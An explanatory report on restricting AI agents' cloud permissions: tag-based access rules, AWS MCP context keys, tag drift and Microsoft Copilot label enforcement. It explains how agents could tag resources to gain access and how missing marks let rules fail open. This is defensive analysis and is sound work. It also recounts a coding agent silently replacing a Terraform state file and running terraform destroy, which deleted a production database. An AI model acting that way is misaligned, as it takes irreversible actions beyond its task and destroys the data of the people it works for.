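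In Kubernetes, a check called NodeRestriction stops a node from adding, changing or removing any label that begins with `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. Administrators put the labels they use for isolation under that prefix, and nodes can still write labels under the company's own prefixes. The designers considered letting administrators configure the list of permitted labels through Kubernetes itself, but rejected this partly because a compromised node might be able to attack the list.

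The protection works only if NodeRestriction is on and administrators use the prefix. A node can still give itself the old `foo/dedicated` label, so administrators have to rename the label and update every application that refers to it. Sidero Labs' *Node Labels and Node Taints* says that NodeRestriction is on by default in Talos, the company's system for running Kubernetes, and that nobody can turn it off.

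AWS reserves the prefix `aws:`, but customers who want a protected prefix must build their own. Island did this with tags that begin with `ctl/`. A principal may write only the `ctl/` tags that its "grant path" allows, and a principal without a grant path may not write any. An organization-wide policy enforces this for every `ctl/` tag, so Island does not need a separate policy statement for each of perhaps 30 governing tags. Other policies then use the tags to decide access.

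For the maintenance agent, the company would rename `env` to something like `ctl/v1/ops/env` and give the agent no grant path. It must rename the tag because Island's policy leaves ordinary tags such as `environment` open to change. The agent could still write cost-center tags. The design does not fully separate setting a tag from benefiting from it, because members of a team may mark resources as belonging to that team. An agent with the infra team's grant path could therefore still give itself access to more resources.

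Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets a company attach custom security attributes to users and applications, and protects those attributes by giving control of them to separate administrators. Microsoft says that by default even Global Administrators, who hold the most powerful role in Entra, cannot read, define or assign them. One role lets an administrator define the attributes and their permitted values, and another lets an administrator assign them. A company can limit either role to a particular set of attributes, such as the engineering department's. Entra records changes to the attributes in a separate log.

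This default is weaker than a permanent ban because a Privileged Role Administrator can assign the attribute roles, and Microsoft's wording implies that more powerful administrators can too. Still, an administrator has to get another role before changing an attribute, which makes accidents less likely and leaves more evidence of deliberate changes. A company can also undo the separation by giving one person both attribute roles, as Microsoft does in its examples.

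Microsoft now recommends these attributes for controlling AI agents. In its example, an administrator sets an agent's AgentApprovalStatus attribute to HR_Approved and an application's Department attribute to HR. A policy then blocks every agent whose approval does not match the application's department. The company has to create that policy itself. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every agent's access request unless a policy blocks unapproved agents.

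The maintenance agent would have no right to assign attributes, so it could not approve itself. But these policies control access to whole applications, so they could keep the agent out of the payroll system but would not determine which virtual machines it may delete. To control deletion, the company would still need to protect the tags on the machines.

### Should tags control access at all?

Some security specialists advise against using tags to control access. One Cloud Please argues that tags are a tool for auditing, billing and automation, and that using them for access control is risky because many services write tags and many people regard tagging permissions as harmless. ramimac.me is less categorical but finds tag-based control on AWS "hard to recommend broadly or unreservedly". deGraaf explains how to use tags to separate an application's test and production versions within one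 account, but advises against it because getting the tags right is a lot of work. Separate accounts for test and production are usually safer and easier.

An AWS account is a container for resources with its own identities and permissions. The company could put its sandbox machines in one account and its production machines in another, and give the agent a role only in the first. On Google Cloud, it could put the 12 sandbox machines in their own project and grant the agent the Compute Admin role there without a condition. The role would then cover only those 12 machines, even if someone later let the agent attach env=sandbox across the whole organization, because no rule would test that tag. The agent could still gain wider access through a powerful service account on one of the 12 machines, as before.

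Separate accounts need maintenance too. AWS notes that customers need central controls as their accounts multiply. A machine that goes from the sandbox to production also has to be moved or rebuilt, whereas with tags the change takes one edit. The extra work gives some protection, because moving a machine to another account is harder to do by accident than changing a tag. Most companies are unlikely to run out of accounts, since AWS allows ten by default but will raise this to as many as 50,000 for customers that qualify.

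The company could instead keep the machines together and limit the agent's permissions in other ways. On AWS, a permissions boundary is a policy that sets the most an identity can ever do, whatever other permissions it receives. A session policy does the same for one set of temporary credentials. Leaving aside permissions attached to the resource itself, the agent can carry out only the actions in

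S ∩ B ∩ R ∩ T,

where S is what the service control policies allow, B is what the permissions boundary allows, R is what the role's own policies grant, and T is what the session policy allows. Only R grants anything. The other three can only take permissions away.

A permissions boundary that excludes every tagging call would enforce the separation rule for the maintenance agent even if an administrator later gave its role broad tagging rights by mistake. AWS's *ABAC for individual resources* recommends both service control policies and permissions boundaries for protecting tags. A boundary that lists forbidden calls has the same coverage problem as the organization-wide policy. Listing only the few calls the agent needs is safer, because this also blocks tagging calls that the company has forgotten or that AWS adds later.

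When someone approves the deletion of build-7, the software that runs the agent could use an even narrower session policy to request credentials that only allow deleting build-7. The agent would then gain nothing by tagging another machine during that task. This works only if the agent cannot obtain credentials without the session policy. The software also needs a way to determine which machines are safe to delete, and if it checks for env=sandbox, the decision depends on the tag again.

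The usual reply is AWS's original argument for tags, that the alternatives do not scale as well. Microsoft's *Create Custom Security Attributes for Agent and Resource Classification* makes this argument for agents, saying that a company without attributes has to choose between all-or-nothing controls and a hand-maintained list of exceptions that becomes unworkable as the number of agents grows. Higher role limits help only a little. AWS (2026) doubled the maximum number of roles per account to 10,000 in May 2026, but somebody still has to write and review those roles.

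This is a good argument for a company with hundreds of projects whose staff and resources change every week. It is much weaker for the maintenance agent, which needs access to one stable group of 12 machines. Giving those machines a separate project or account takes little effort and removes the need to protect the tag. Tags make more sense within such a boundary, where a mistake can do less damage. AWS suggests using them this way, to give several teams in the same account access to different resources. deGraaf makes another exception for large, disorganized accounts, where adding tags may be less work than separating the applications.

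Separate accounts are also awkward for occasional exceptions, such as letting the agent restart one production machine during an emergency. ramimac.me considers a tag-based version of the two-person rule for this. One authorized person attaches an exception tag that records their identity, and only a different person may then carry out the action. Having a human attach the tag and the agent do the restart would apply the separation rule to a single action. However, AWS tags do not expire, and ramimac.me found no way to make an access rule ignore a tag after, say, ten minutes. A separate program has to remove the exception tag, and if that program fails, the agent keeps its access to the production machine.

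## Who should state that a request comes from an agent?

The maintenance agent runs under its own identity, so a rule can name it. Many coding agents have no identity of their own. A developer at the same company might run a coding assistant on a laptop and let it use the AWS credentials already stored there. Those credentials would then identify the developer as the one who terminated build-7, even if the assistant sent the request.

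To treat an agent's requests differently from other requests, the platform needs an attribute, or mark, stating that a request comes from an agent. This mark usually takes access away, whereas env=sandbox grants it, so an agent gains access when the mark is missing.

### Why an agent should get less than the developer

Developers often have broad permissions because their employers rely on their judgment. An administrator who may delete anything in S3 storage recognizes production data and leaves it alone. An agent with the same permission lacks that judgment, and AWS describes several ways it could cause harm. The model might mistake production data for temporary files, or wrongly conclude that frequently used data is unused and delete it to save money. Planted instructions could mislead the model, or a compromised MCP server could misuse the agent's credentials.

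The company could create a narrower role for the assistant, but each developer would have to choose it. The company could also put a permissions boundary on the developer's role, but that would restrict the developer too. If requests from agents are marked, the company can keep one role and refuse some requests only when they come from an agent.

### A mark that the platform adds

AWS operates several MCP servers for its customers. The most general one, the AWS MCP Server, became generally available on May 6, 2026 (AWS, 2026). An agent can call any of more than 15,000 AWS operations through a single tool on this server. Because the same tool can read a file or delete a database, a condition on the tool's name, like the one Google Cloud offers, would achieve little. The rule has to restrict the operation instead.

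In a post on March 2, 2026, AWS presented two context keys for this purpose. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request comes through any MCP server that AWS manages. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that works with EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service. If the assistant tries to terminate build-7 through the AWS MCP Server, the request goes through three steps:

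1. The assistant sends the request to the server with the developer's credentials.
2. The server checks the credentials, adds both keys and forwards the request to EC2.
3. EC2 compares the request with the developer's ordinary permissions and with any rule that tests the keys.

This statement in the developer's policy would stop the assistant at the third step:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
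  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}
}
```

The developer can still terminate machines directly. The assistant cannot remove or alter the key on a request it sends through the server, because AWS adds the key inside its own service, where AWS says callers cannot forge it. To keep agents off these servers altogether, a company can use the same condition in an organization-wide policy that denies every action.

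The key shows that a request came through one of AWS's servers. This is usually good evidence that an agent sent it, because the servers exist for agents, but it does not show that a model chose the action. The key would have the same value if a person used the server to send a particular command.

### A mark that the customer's server adds

Companies can also run their own MCP servers, using either programs that AWS publishes or their own code. These servers do not add the two context keys. Instead, a company can modify its server to attach session tags, such as AccessType=AI, when it requests temporary credentials for a role. The tags last as long as the session, and a rule can test them:

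```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType": "AI"}}
}
```

This rule is as short as the other one, but it depends on the server's code. AWS warns that customers have to trust that nobody has modified it. Customers also have to patch the server, check its dependencies, and make sure every copy of the server attaches the right tags.

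An honest mistake can do as much harm as tampering. If a company runs ten copies of its server and updates only nine, requests from the tenth have no mark. Similarly, a rule that tests for `AI` would miss requests from a server that writes `AccessType=ai`, because `StringEquals` is case-sensitive.

However, a company that runs its own server needs the mark less. The server can request credentials for a role with few permissions, or narrow them further with a session policy, so the tag is only a second layer of protection. AWS's managed servers pass the developer's credentials through unchanged, and the company cannot modify those servers to narrow the credentials. AWS therefore calls the context keys the primary way to restrict the agent more than the developer.

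### What happens when the mark is missing

A mark can be true, false or missing. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a condition that looks for a particular value does not match if the key is missing.

The table shows the results for a request to terminate a machine. Another policy already allows the request only in the first row. For the session tag, "true" means AI and "false" means any other value.

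| Rule | Mark is true | Mark is missing | Mark is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if the mark is true | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow only if the mark is true | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Allow only if the mark is false | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

If the mark is missing, the deny rule fails open and both allow rules fail closed. Unfortunately, only the deny rule suits a developer and an assistant that share credentials. Allowing termination only if the mark is true would let the assistant terminate machines and stop the developer from doing so.

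Adding `IfExists` to the end of the comparison's name, as in `BoolIfExists`, makes an AWS deny rule fail closed, because a missing key then counts as a match. But the developer's direct requests have no mark either, so the rule would block the developer too. The original rule relies on the absence of a mark to identify people, so it cannot distinguish a person from an agent whose mark is missing.

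An older AWS condition key has a similar problem that is easier to solve. It records whether someone used multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a phone, to obtain temporary credentials. Requests that use long-term access keys don't include this condition key, so a rule that denies requests only when it is false lets all of those through. AWS advises against that rule and recommends `BoolIfExists`, which also denies requests without the condition key. This works because the company wants to admit only people who can show that they used multi-factor authentication, so it can deny requests that lack this evidence. With agent marks, callers benefit when the mark is missing.

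The company cannot treat multi-factor authentication as proof that a person made a request. The multi-factor authentication key shows how someone obtained the credentials, and its value would be the same if an assistant used them.

A company that runs its own MCP server can close the gap for the server's role by making every allow statement for that role require AccessType=AI. A session without the tag then has no permissions, unless another policy grants some, and the deny rule applies to every session with the tag. Developers keep their access as long as they use other roles for their own work.

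AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is false or missing when a developer calls a service directly. In its reference for context keys, AWS describes the value as false on direct calls but also lists the key as present only when an MCP server makes the request. Elsewhere, AWS says direct requests do not contain the key. The deny rule gives the same result either way. But a company that allowed termination only if the key was false could lock out its developers if the key is missing, and one that denied every request containing the key might lock them out if it is present and false. Testing whether the key is true avoids both problems.

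### Rules that look right but do not work

These conditions are easy to get wrong, even for AWS. In its post introducing the keys, AWS gave a policy meant to allow EKS operations through the EKS server but not through the AWS MCP Server. Its deny statement applied whenever `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` was not equal to the EKS server's name. A "not equal" condition also matches when the key is missing, so the statement would also deny a developer's direct calls. In a later version from AWS, the denial applies only if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true, which limits it to requests from managed servers.

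Developers would probably notice that mistake because it blocks too much, but a mistake that blocks too little is easier to miss. AWS's *IAM Conditions*, a workshop exercise, asks participants to stop agents from deleting S3 data. Its rule denies requests when `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equals "true", but according to AWS's reference, the key contains a server's name, so the rule should never match. The exercise's automatic check looks only for a policy that contains one of the two keys, so the faulty rule would pass. Participants also have to ask their agent to delete a test object, which is a much better check because it shows whether the rule works.

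A third key with a similar name, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, applies when an MCP server authorizes one of its own actions. AWS notes that it does not cover the server's calls to other services, so a rule that tested this key would not stop the assistant from terminating build-7.

A correct rule can also stop working when the platform changes, even if nobody edits the rule. The AWS MCP Server used to have its own permissions, including `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, and customers could block the server by denying them. AWS then moved the access decision to the services that the server calls. It now tells customers that deny rules for the old permissions no longer have any effect and that they must use the context keys instead.

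### The role still sets the limit

Both marks cover only requests that an agent makes through an MCP server. AWS states this limit and tells customers to rely on the permissions of the underlying role for everything else. If the developer's role cannot terminate machines, the assistant cannot terminate them either, whether or not its requests carry a mark.

A company that calculates the assistant's effective reach should therefore ignore the mark. If the developer's role can terminate all 200 virtual machines, the assistant's reach is 200, even with the deny rule in place. The rule still stops mistakes on the route the company expects the agent to take, but it does not justify giving the agent a broad role. AWS recommends limiting roles to the minimum permissions an agent needs for its task.

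### Caller, platform or a third party

The two AWS marks are examples of a wider difference between attributes that the platform supplies and those that the caller supplies. AWS's context keys include both, and a policy tests them in the same way:

| Attribute | Who supplies the value | What a rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:UserAgent`, the name of the calling program | The caller, with each request | The caller's honesty |
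| A session tag | The software that requests the credentials | That software's code |
| `aws:SourceIdentity`, the original user behind a session | The caller that first sets it | The first value being correct |
| `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | AWS | AWS's own systems |

AWS warns customers not to use `aws:UserAgent` to keep out unauthorized callers, because callers can supply any value. The source identity is more reliable because nobody can change it once it is set, although it may have been false when it was set. AWS explains that it persists even when someone uses the session's credentials to assume another role. Customers can also restrict a role to callers whose source identity is on a list.

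Whether a system can rely on a value from the caller depends on what the caller could gain by giving a wrong one. A program's name is fine for counting how many developers use each assistant, since a wrong name changes only the statistics. But if a mark reduces an agent's access, the agent has more access when the mark is missing. The rule that no identity should both set a governing tag and benefit from it therefore also means that an agent should not be able to decide whether its requests have the mark.

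A company can also have a third party vouch for the mark. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) proposes this for agents on engineers' laptops. Software on the laptop detects whether an agent is responsible for a request. The company's identity provider, the service that signs its employees in, then issues a token that records whether the request is for a person or an agent, and which agent and session it belongs to. A new AWS feature adds this information to AWS's logs.

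The identity provider can protect the statement from later changes, but the statement is accurate only if the laptop detected the agent correctly. Steele relies on information that coding agents leave when they start other programs, such as a session number, and points out that agents generally do not try to hide. That seems good enough for Steele's purpose, which is to find out which agent made a mistake. It is weaker support for a rule that must hold against a compromised agent, because the information comes from the agent's own software.

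### Giving each agent its own identity

Agents would need a mark less if they stopped borrowing developers' credentials. At its annual conference in December 2026, AWS announced a preview of separate identities for agents. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that AWS compares a program's environment with a template before it issues short-lived credentials. The platform thus checks where the program is running instead of accepting the program's own description. One type of credential lasts at most an hour, and another lasts 12 hours by default.

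The preview supports EKS and two parts of Bedrock AgentCore. These are hosted environments, so the preview does not yet cover an assistant running on a developer's laptop.

A separate identity also does not narrow an agent's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent with a broad role can still do everything the role allows, whatever its identity is called. The article quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Under that principle alone, the assistant could still terminate every machine that the developer can. To give the assistant less access, the company has to write narrower permissions for the new identity.

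## How do tags and records become wrong, or go unread, without an attacker?

An access rule can give the wrong answer even if nobody tampers with a tag and every agent has its own identity. Whoever attaches a tag records what they know or assume about a resource then. The resource may change later, and often nothing prompts anyone to update the tag. Tag drift is the growing gap between a company's tags and the facts about its resources.

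### How tags drift

Build-7's env=sandbox tag was correct when someone attached it. The machine now serves customers, so the tag is wrong, but the maintenance agent may still delete the machine.

Other tags are wrong from the start. Teams often create machines from a template, and a team that launches a production service from a sandbox template also copies its tags. On Google Cloud, where machines inherit tags from their folder, someone who puts a project in the wrong folder can give every machine in the project a sandbox tag. Nobody edits a tag in that case, so a log of tag changes might not show the mistake.

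Some machines have no `env` tag at all. An engineer who starts a machine by hand during an outage may not tag it. Misspellings have a similar effect. AWS customers can type any value, so one team may write `env=production`, another `env=prod` and a third `env=Production`. All three mean the same thing to a person, but a rule that looks for exactly `production` matches only the first. Google Cloud's fixed list of values for each key largely prevents this, though a user can still pick the wrong value.

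A program that reads only tags can list the machines with no env tag and the values that are not on an approved list. It cannot detect that build-7's tag is out of date, because `sandbox` is a valid value. To find that error, the program needs other evidence about the machine, such as whether it receives customer traffic.

### What a missing tag does

The effect of a missing tag depends on how the company wrote the rule. Suppose 60 of the company's 200 machines serve customers. Of these, 50 are tagged env=production, seven have no env tag, two are tagged env=prod, and build-7 is tagged env=sandbox. The company could let the agent delete only machines tagged env=sandbox, or any machine not tagged env=production.

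| env tag on a machine that serves customers | Machines | Allow only if env=sandbox | Allow all, but deny if env=production |
|---|---|---|---|
| `production` | 50 | Refused | Refused |
| None | 7 | Refused | Allowed |
| `prod` | 2 | Refused | Allowed |
| `sandbox` | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |

The allow rule blocks access when the tag is missing or misspelled, and it exposes one customer-facing machine. The deny rule allows access in those cases and exposes ten. If each machine has only one env value, the deny rule always exposes at least as many production machines as the allow rule, because any production machine wrongly tagged `sandbox` also lacks the `production` tag.

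A deny rule can fail closed too if the company words it differently. On AWS, a "not equal" condition also matches a missing tag. A statement that denies deletion whenever `env` is not `sandbox` therefore protects the untagged machines and the two with `env=prod`, and leaves only build-7 exposed.

A rule that fails closed stops the agent from cleaning up a sandbox machine that nobody tagged, and a similar rule for urgent repairs could delay them. But people tend to notice these errors, because work stops and somebody complains. When a rule fails open, everything seems to work until the agent deletes the wrong machine.

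On Google Cloud, a company can also use inheritance to set a safe default. If it attaches env=production to the whole organization, any machine without a closer env tag inherits that value, and the deny rule protects it. But every machine then appears to have a tag, including those nobody has assessed. A tag coverage report would show 100%, so the company would have to count inherited values separately to find the machines that still need attention.

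### A wrong list at DataTalks.Club

Records other than tags can also make a resource eligible for deletion. On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production systems behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. Alexey Grigorev, who managed those systems, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

Grigorev set up cloud resources with Terraform, which keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the existing resources in that file and shows what Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources in the state file.

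That evening, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised keeping the website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started building it again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources, asked the agent why it was creating so many, and canceled the command. By then, Terraform had created some duplicates.

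Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the course platform.

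The agent then said it could not finish the job that way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". This sounded reasonable to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the platform's database, its private network, its load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automated snapshots were gone too, because the deletion request to AWS had included them. Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the AWS bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows.

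### Why a state file works like a tag

AWS checked Grigorev's credentials, which were broad enough to delete everything, and carried out the requests. No access rule tested the state file, but the file determined which resources `terraform destroy` would try to delete. For that command, an entry in the file had much the same effect as env=sandbox has for the maintenance agent.

Let L be the resources that the state file lists and P the resources that the credentials allow Terraform to delete. Leaving aside technical failures, the command deletes

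L ∩ P.

P always included the production systems, but they were safe from this command while L contained only the duplicates. When the agent swapped the files, L came to include the course platform, although nobody had changed a permission.

A conditional grant restricts every request the agent makes under it, whichever program the agent uses, but a state file restricts only Terraform. Claude Code had just been deleting resources without Terraform, so the file could direct the agent's deletions but could not prevent others.

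The older state file also correctly listed the resources that Terraform had created for the course platform, so a check of its accuracy could have found no errors. But it was the wrong list to use for deleting that night's duplicates.

Tags might not have prevented the loss either. Terraform can write tags from the configuration files, so duplicates built from the same files could have the same tags as the originals. To tell them apart, a rule would have needed something unique to the new resources, such as their creation time or a tag identifying that run.

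Grigorev has since moved the state file to S3, so it no longer depends on one computer. This addresses the first mistake, running Terraform without the file, but does less about the second. The new website and the course platform shared one setup, so a complete and current state file would eventually have listed both, and `terraform destroy` would still have deleted production.

The other safeguards do not rely on having the right list:

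- Deletion protection is now on in both Terraform and AWS. Someone can still switch it off from the command line, but one mistaken command is no longer enough.
- Grigorev keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, including copies in S3 with earlier versions preserved.
- Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.
- Agents may no longer run Terraform commands or write files. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands by hand.

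Grigorev is also considering separate AWS accounts for the development and production versions of AI Shipping Labs. If the website and the course platform had been in separate accounts with separate credentials, the agent working on the website could not have deleted the platform, whichever state file it used.

### Correct labels that Copilot ignored

An access rule can also fail when the metadata is correct. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents and email. Companies can mark these with sensitivity labels such as Confidential, and then use Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) system to write a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a chosen label. According to Microsoft, Copilot may still cite the item but does not use its contents.

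In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized confidential emails despite such rules. In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Messages in other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

The fault dates from January 21 at the latest. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a publication for administrators, customers first reported it that day. But according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft's alerts don't make clear whether the date refers to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued its advisory on February 3 and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. The fix was still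 rolling out on February 10. On February 19, Microsoft was monitoring the remaining environments and expected to finish by its next update, due on February 24.

Microsoft described the problem in its advisory as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and the advisory attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

Microsoft then told The Stack that Copilot could return content from confidential emails a user had written and that were in their own Drafts and Sent Items. It said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the messages. Microsoft had already deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

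The statement about access is plausible, because Copilot runs each prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it, and people can normally read the emails they have written. But the companies had written their rules to keep confidential text out of Copilot even when the user was allowed to read it, and those rules failed. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had sent data outside customers' organizations or whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within them.

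The fault also shows that policy integrity and attribute integrity are not enough. An auditor could have confirmed that nobody had changed the rule and that every message had the right label, and still missed the problem. The easiest way to find it was to ask Copilot about a labeled message in Sent Items. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros considers this test so obvious that it questions how Microsoft checks its software before release.

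### Other places where labels go unread

Some labels go unread because of a product's design rather than a bug. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Copilot used to look up a file's label by its address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. A file on an employee's laptop has no such address, so the data loss prevention (DLP) rule did not stop Copilot from processing it, even if its label was correct. In February 2026, Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced that these programs would instead supply the label directly. By July 17, Microsoft had marked the change as launched.

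Compressed files caused a similar problem for rules that run on employees' computers. Planet's *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that these rules could miss labeled files inside a ZIP archive until Microsoft extended them to archives.

Microsoft also documents that the Copilot rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before January 1, 2025, and that DLP does not scan files that users upload with a prompt. In December, Hoitingh (2026) warned in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until a planned preview arrived.

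A company may also label files without setting up any rule that uses the labels. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes a document library labeled Highly Confidential with no DLP rule for Copilot. An employee who has had access to the library since joining a project three years ago can have Copilot summarize the board papers in it, despite the label.

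Another setting stops Copilot from using files that carry a given label, but only in some programs. Bertram explains that the setting blocks Copilot from working with the files in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but that their contents remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the setting only in Word might wrongly conclude that it worked everywhere.

### Sensitive files without a label

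*Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing files with particular labels. A file without a label doesn't match the rule, so Copilot can process it for anyone who has access to it. The rule fails open, as does a rule that protects only machines tagged env=production. Bertram also notes that a company cannot write a catch-all rule for unlabeled files.

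Many files have no label because they are old. Since 2022, companies have been able to set a default label for a SharePoint library, which is applied to new and updated files. Redmond (2026) points out in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* that older files stay unlabeled if nobody has modified them since the default was set. A contract from 2019 may therefore have no label, even in a library where new files are labeled Confidential by default.

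Microsoft now offers a policy that applies the library's default label to these older files. Redmond calls it a good idea but notes that each customer may have only one such policy, covering up to ten sites. A default label is based on the library a file is in, not on the file's contents. It is likely to mark some harmless files as confidential, and it can give a sensitive file too weak a label if somebody saved it in the wrong library.

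Software can also apply labels inconsistently. In 이경인 (2026), *New Outlook + Copilot draft*, an administrator reports that whether a reply written with Copilot received a label depended on how the user inserted the draft into the message. This affected one user, so it may be a local fault. Files that Copilot creates are labeled by a separate mechanism. Since July 2026, they have inherited the highest label in the data they draw on, according to Kusenberg (2026), *Copilot Created the Document*.

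A company can check the contents of its data instead of relying on labels. Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) system recognizes sensitive information such as credit card and passport numbers, and Microsoft already uses this to check the text that users type into Copilot. But the check does not cover the files that Copilot reads to answer the prompt. Copilot might not answer a prompt that contains a customer's passport number, but it could reveal the same number from an unlabeled file if an employee asks for "the customer's travel details."

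The gap extends to Cowork, another of Microsoft's AI products. In September 2026, Microsoft announced DLP for Cowork that would block labeled sources and sensitive prompts, but the announcement did not mention unlabeled files. On December 3, WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reported that Microsoft was planning a control that would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive, even if they had no label. The article gives January 2027 as the estimated date for both the preview and general availability.

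Hoitingh expects protection based on content to reduce companies' dependence on labeling everything. It should help most with material that has a recognizable form, such as a list of card numbers, and less with something like a plan to close a factory, which may contain no such pattern. The control also depends on earlier classification, so a file that the software has not yet examined, or has misjudged, would presumably still get through. The classification result is itself metadata and can become outdated when someone edits the file.

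### Which remedy catches which error?

Companies can look for drift, refuse access by default, or test whether the platform applies its rules. Each of these misses errors that another would catch.

| Error | Drift detection | Refusal by default | Enforcement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag or label is missing | Finds it | Blocks access | Shows whether the rule fails open |
| The value is misspelled | Finds it if there is a list of valid values | Blocks access | Shows the effect if the test includes a misspelling |
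| The value is valid but wrong, as on build-7 | Finds it only with other evidence | Does not help | Does not help |
| The platform ignores a correct label | Does not help | Helps only if the platform applies the refusal | Finds it in the places tested |

Drift detection means regularly comparing records with reality. The simplest kind looks for missing or invalid tags, as the daily tagging agent described by Infracost does. It takes little effort, but it cannot prevent harm between scans, and it would never flag build-7, whose env=sandbox tag is present and valid. A better program would also compare that tag with evidence its author does not control, such as network traffic or the data stored on the machine.

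`terraform plan` is also a kind of drift detection. At DataTalks.Club, it proposed creating a whole platform that already existed, a clear sign that the record was wrong. Grigorev saw this only after the agent had moved on to applying the changes. Requiring a person to approve the plan first would have prevented the duplicates and the cleanup that ended in the deletion.

Refusal by default is the best of the three for actions that nobody can easily undo. It makes missing and misspelled tags harmless even before anyone finds them. The main difficulty is introducing it, since an agent that has been working on untagged machines will suddenly stop. A company can first log the requests that the stricter rule would refuse, correct the tags on the machines involved, and then switch the rule on.

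With Copilot, a company has to approximate this, because the DLP rule cannot catch unlabeled files. One option is Restricted Content Discovery, which Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends using alongside the DLP rule. It hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot, so the labels on individual files matter less. This is crude, because it also hides the site's harmless files.

Another option is to encrypt the most sensitive files. Copilot can process an encrypted file only if the user has the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. Bertram explains that a label that encrypts the file and withholds EXTRACT blocks summaries everywhere, including in places the DLP rule doesn't cover. Encryption denies Copilot access by default, whereas a DLP rule has to block it. But users can no longer copy text from the file, so encryption suits a few documents better than a whole company's archive, and someone still has to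 choose which files need it.

A company has to test enforcement to find a fault like Copilot's, which neither drift detection nor better labeling would have revealed. *Oversharing, Labels, and Data Protection* recommends using two files with the same text and permissions, only one of them labeled. If Copilot refuses to process the labeled file but processes the other, the label caused the refusal. If it refuses both, the test is inconclusive, because something else may be blocking them. Bertram also suggests that the administrator enter the same prompt before and after switching the rule on.

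Microsoft 365 for IT Pros ran a similar test after the fault became known, sending a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with a Confidential label. Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the contents. The rule was working by then, but the fix had already reached the publication's systems, so the test could not show how Copilot had behaved in January.

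An administrator who ran this test in January on a message in the inbox would probably have seen the rule work, since the fault seemed to affect only Sent Items and Drafts. The test therefore has to cover every place where a label might go unread, including files on laptops, attachments and uploads. The company also needs to repeat it, because the platform's code can change while the rule stays the same. A program that queried Copilot daily about a labeled message in Sent Items could have detected the fault up to 13 days before Microsoft's advisory. Hoitingh recommends repeated tests for content-based rules too, because Microsoft is changing the classifiers that determine what those rules match.

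A correct DLP rule can fail a test because it has not taken effect yet. Microsoft says changes to a DLP policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, and Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some new policies took much longer. The administrator should repeat the test before changing the rule, but should not assume the data is safe in the meantime.

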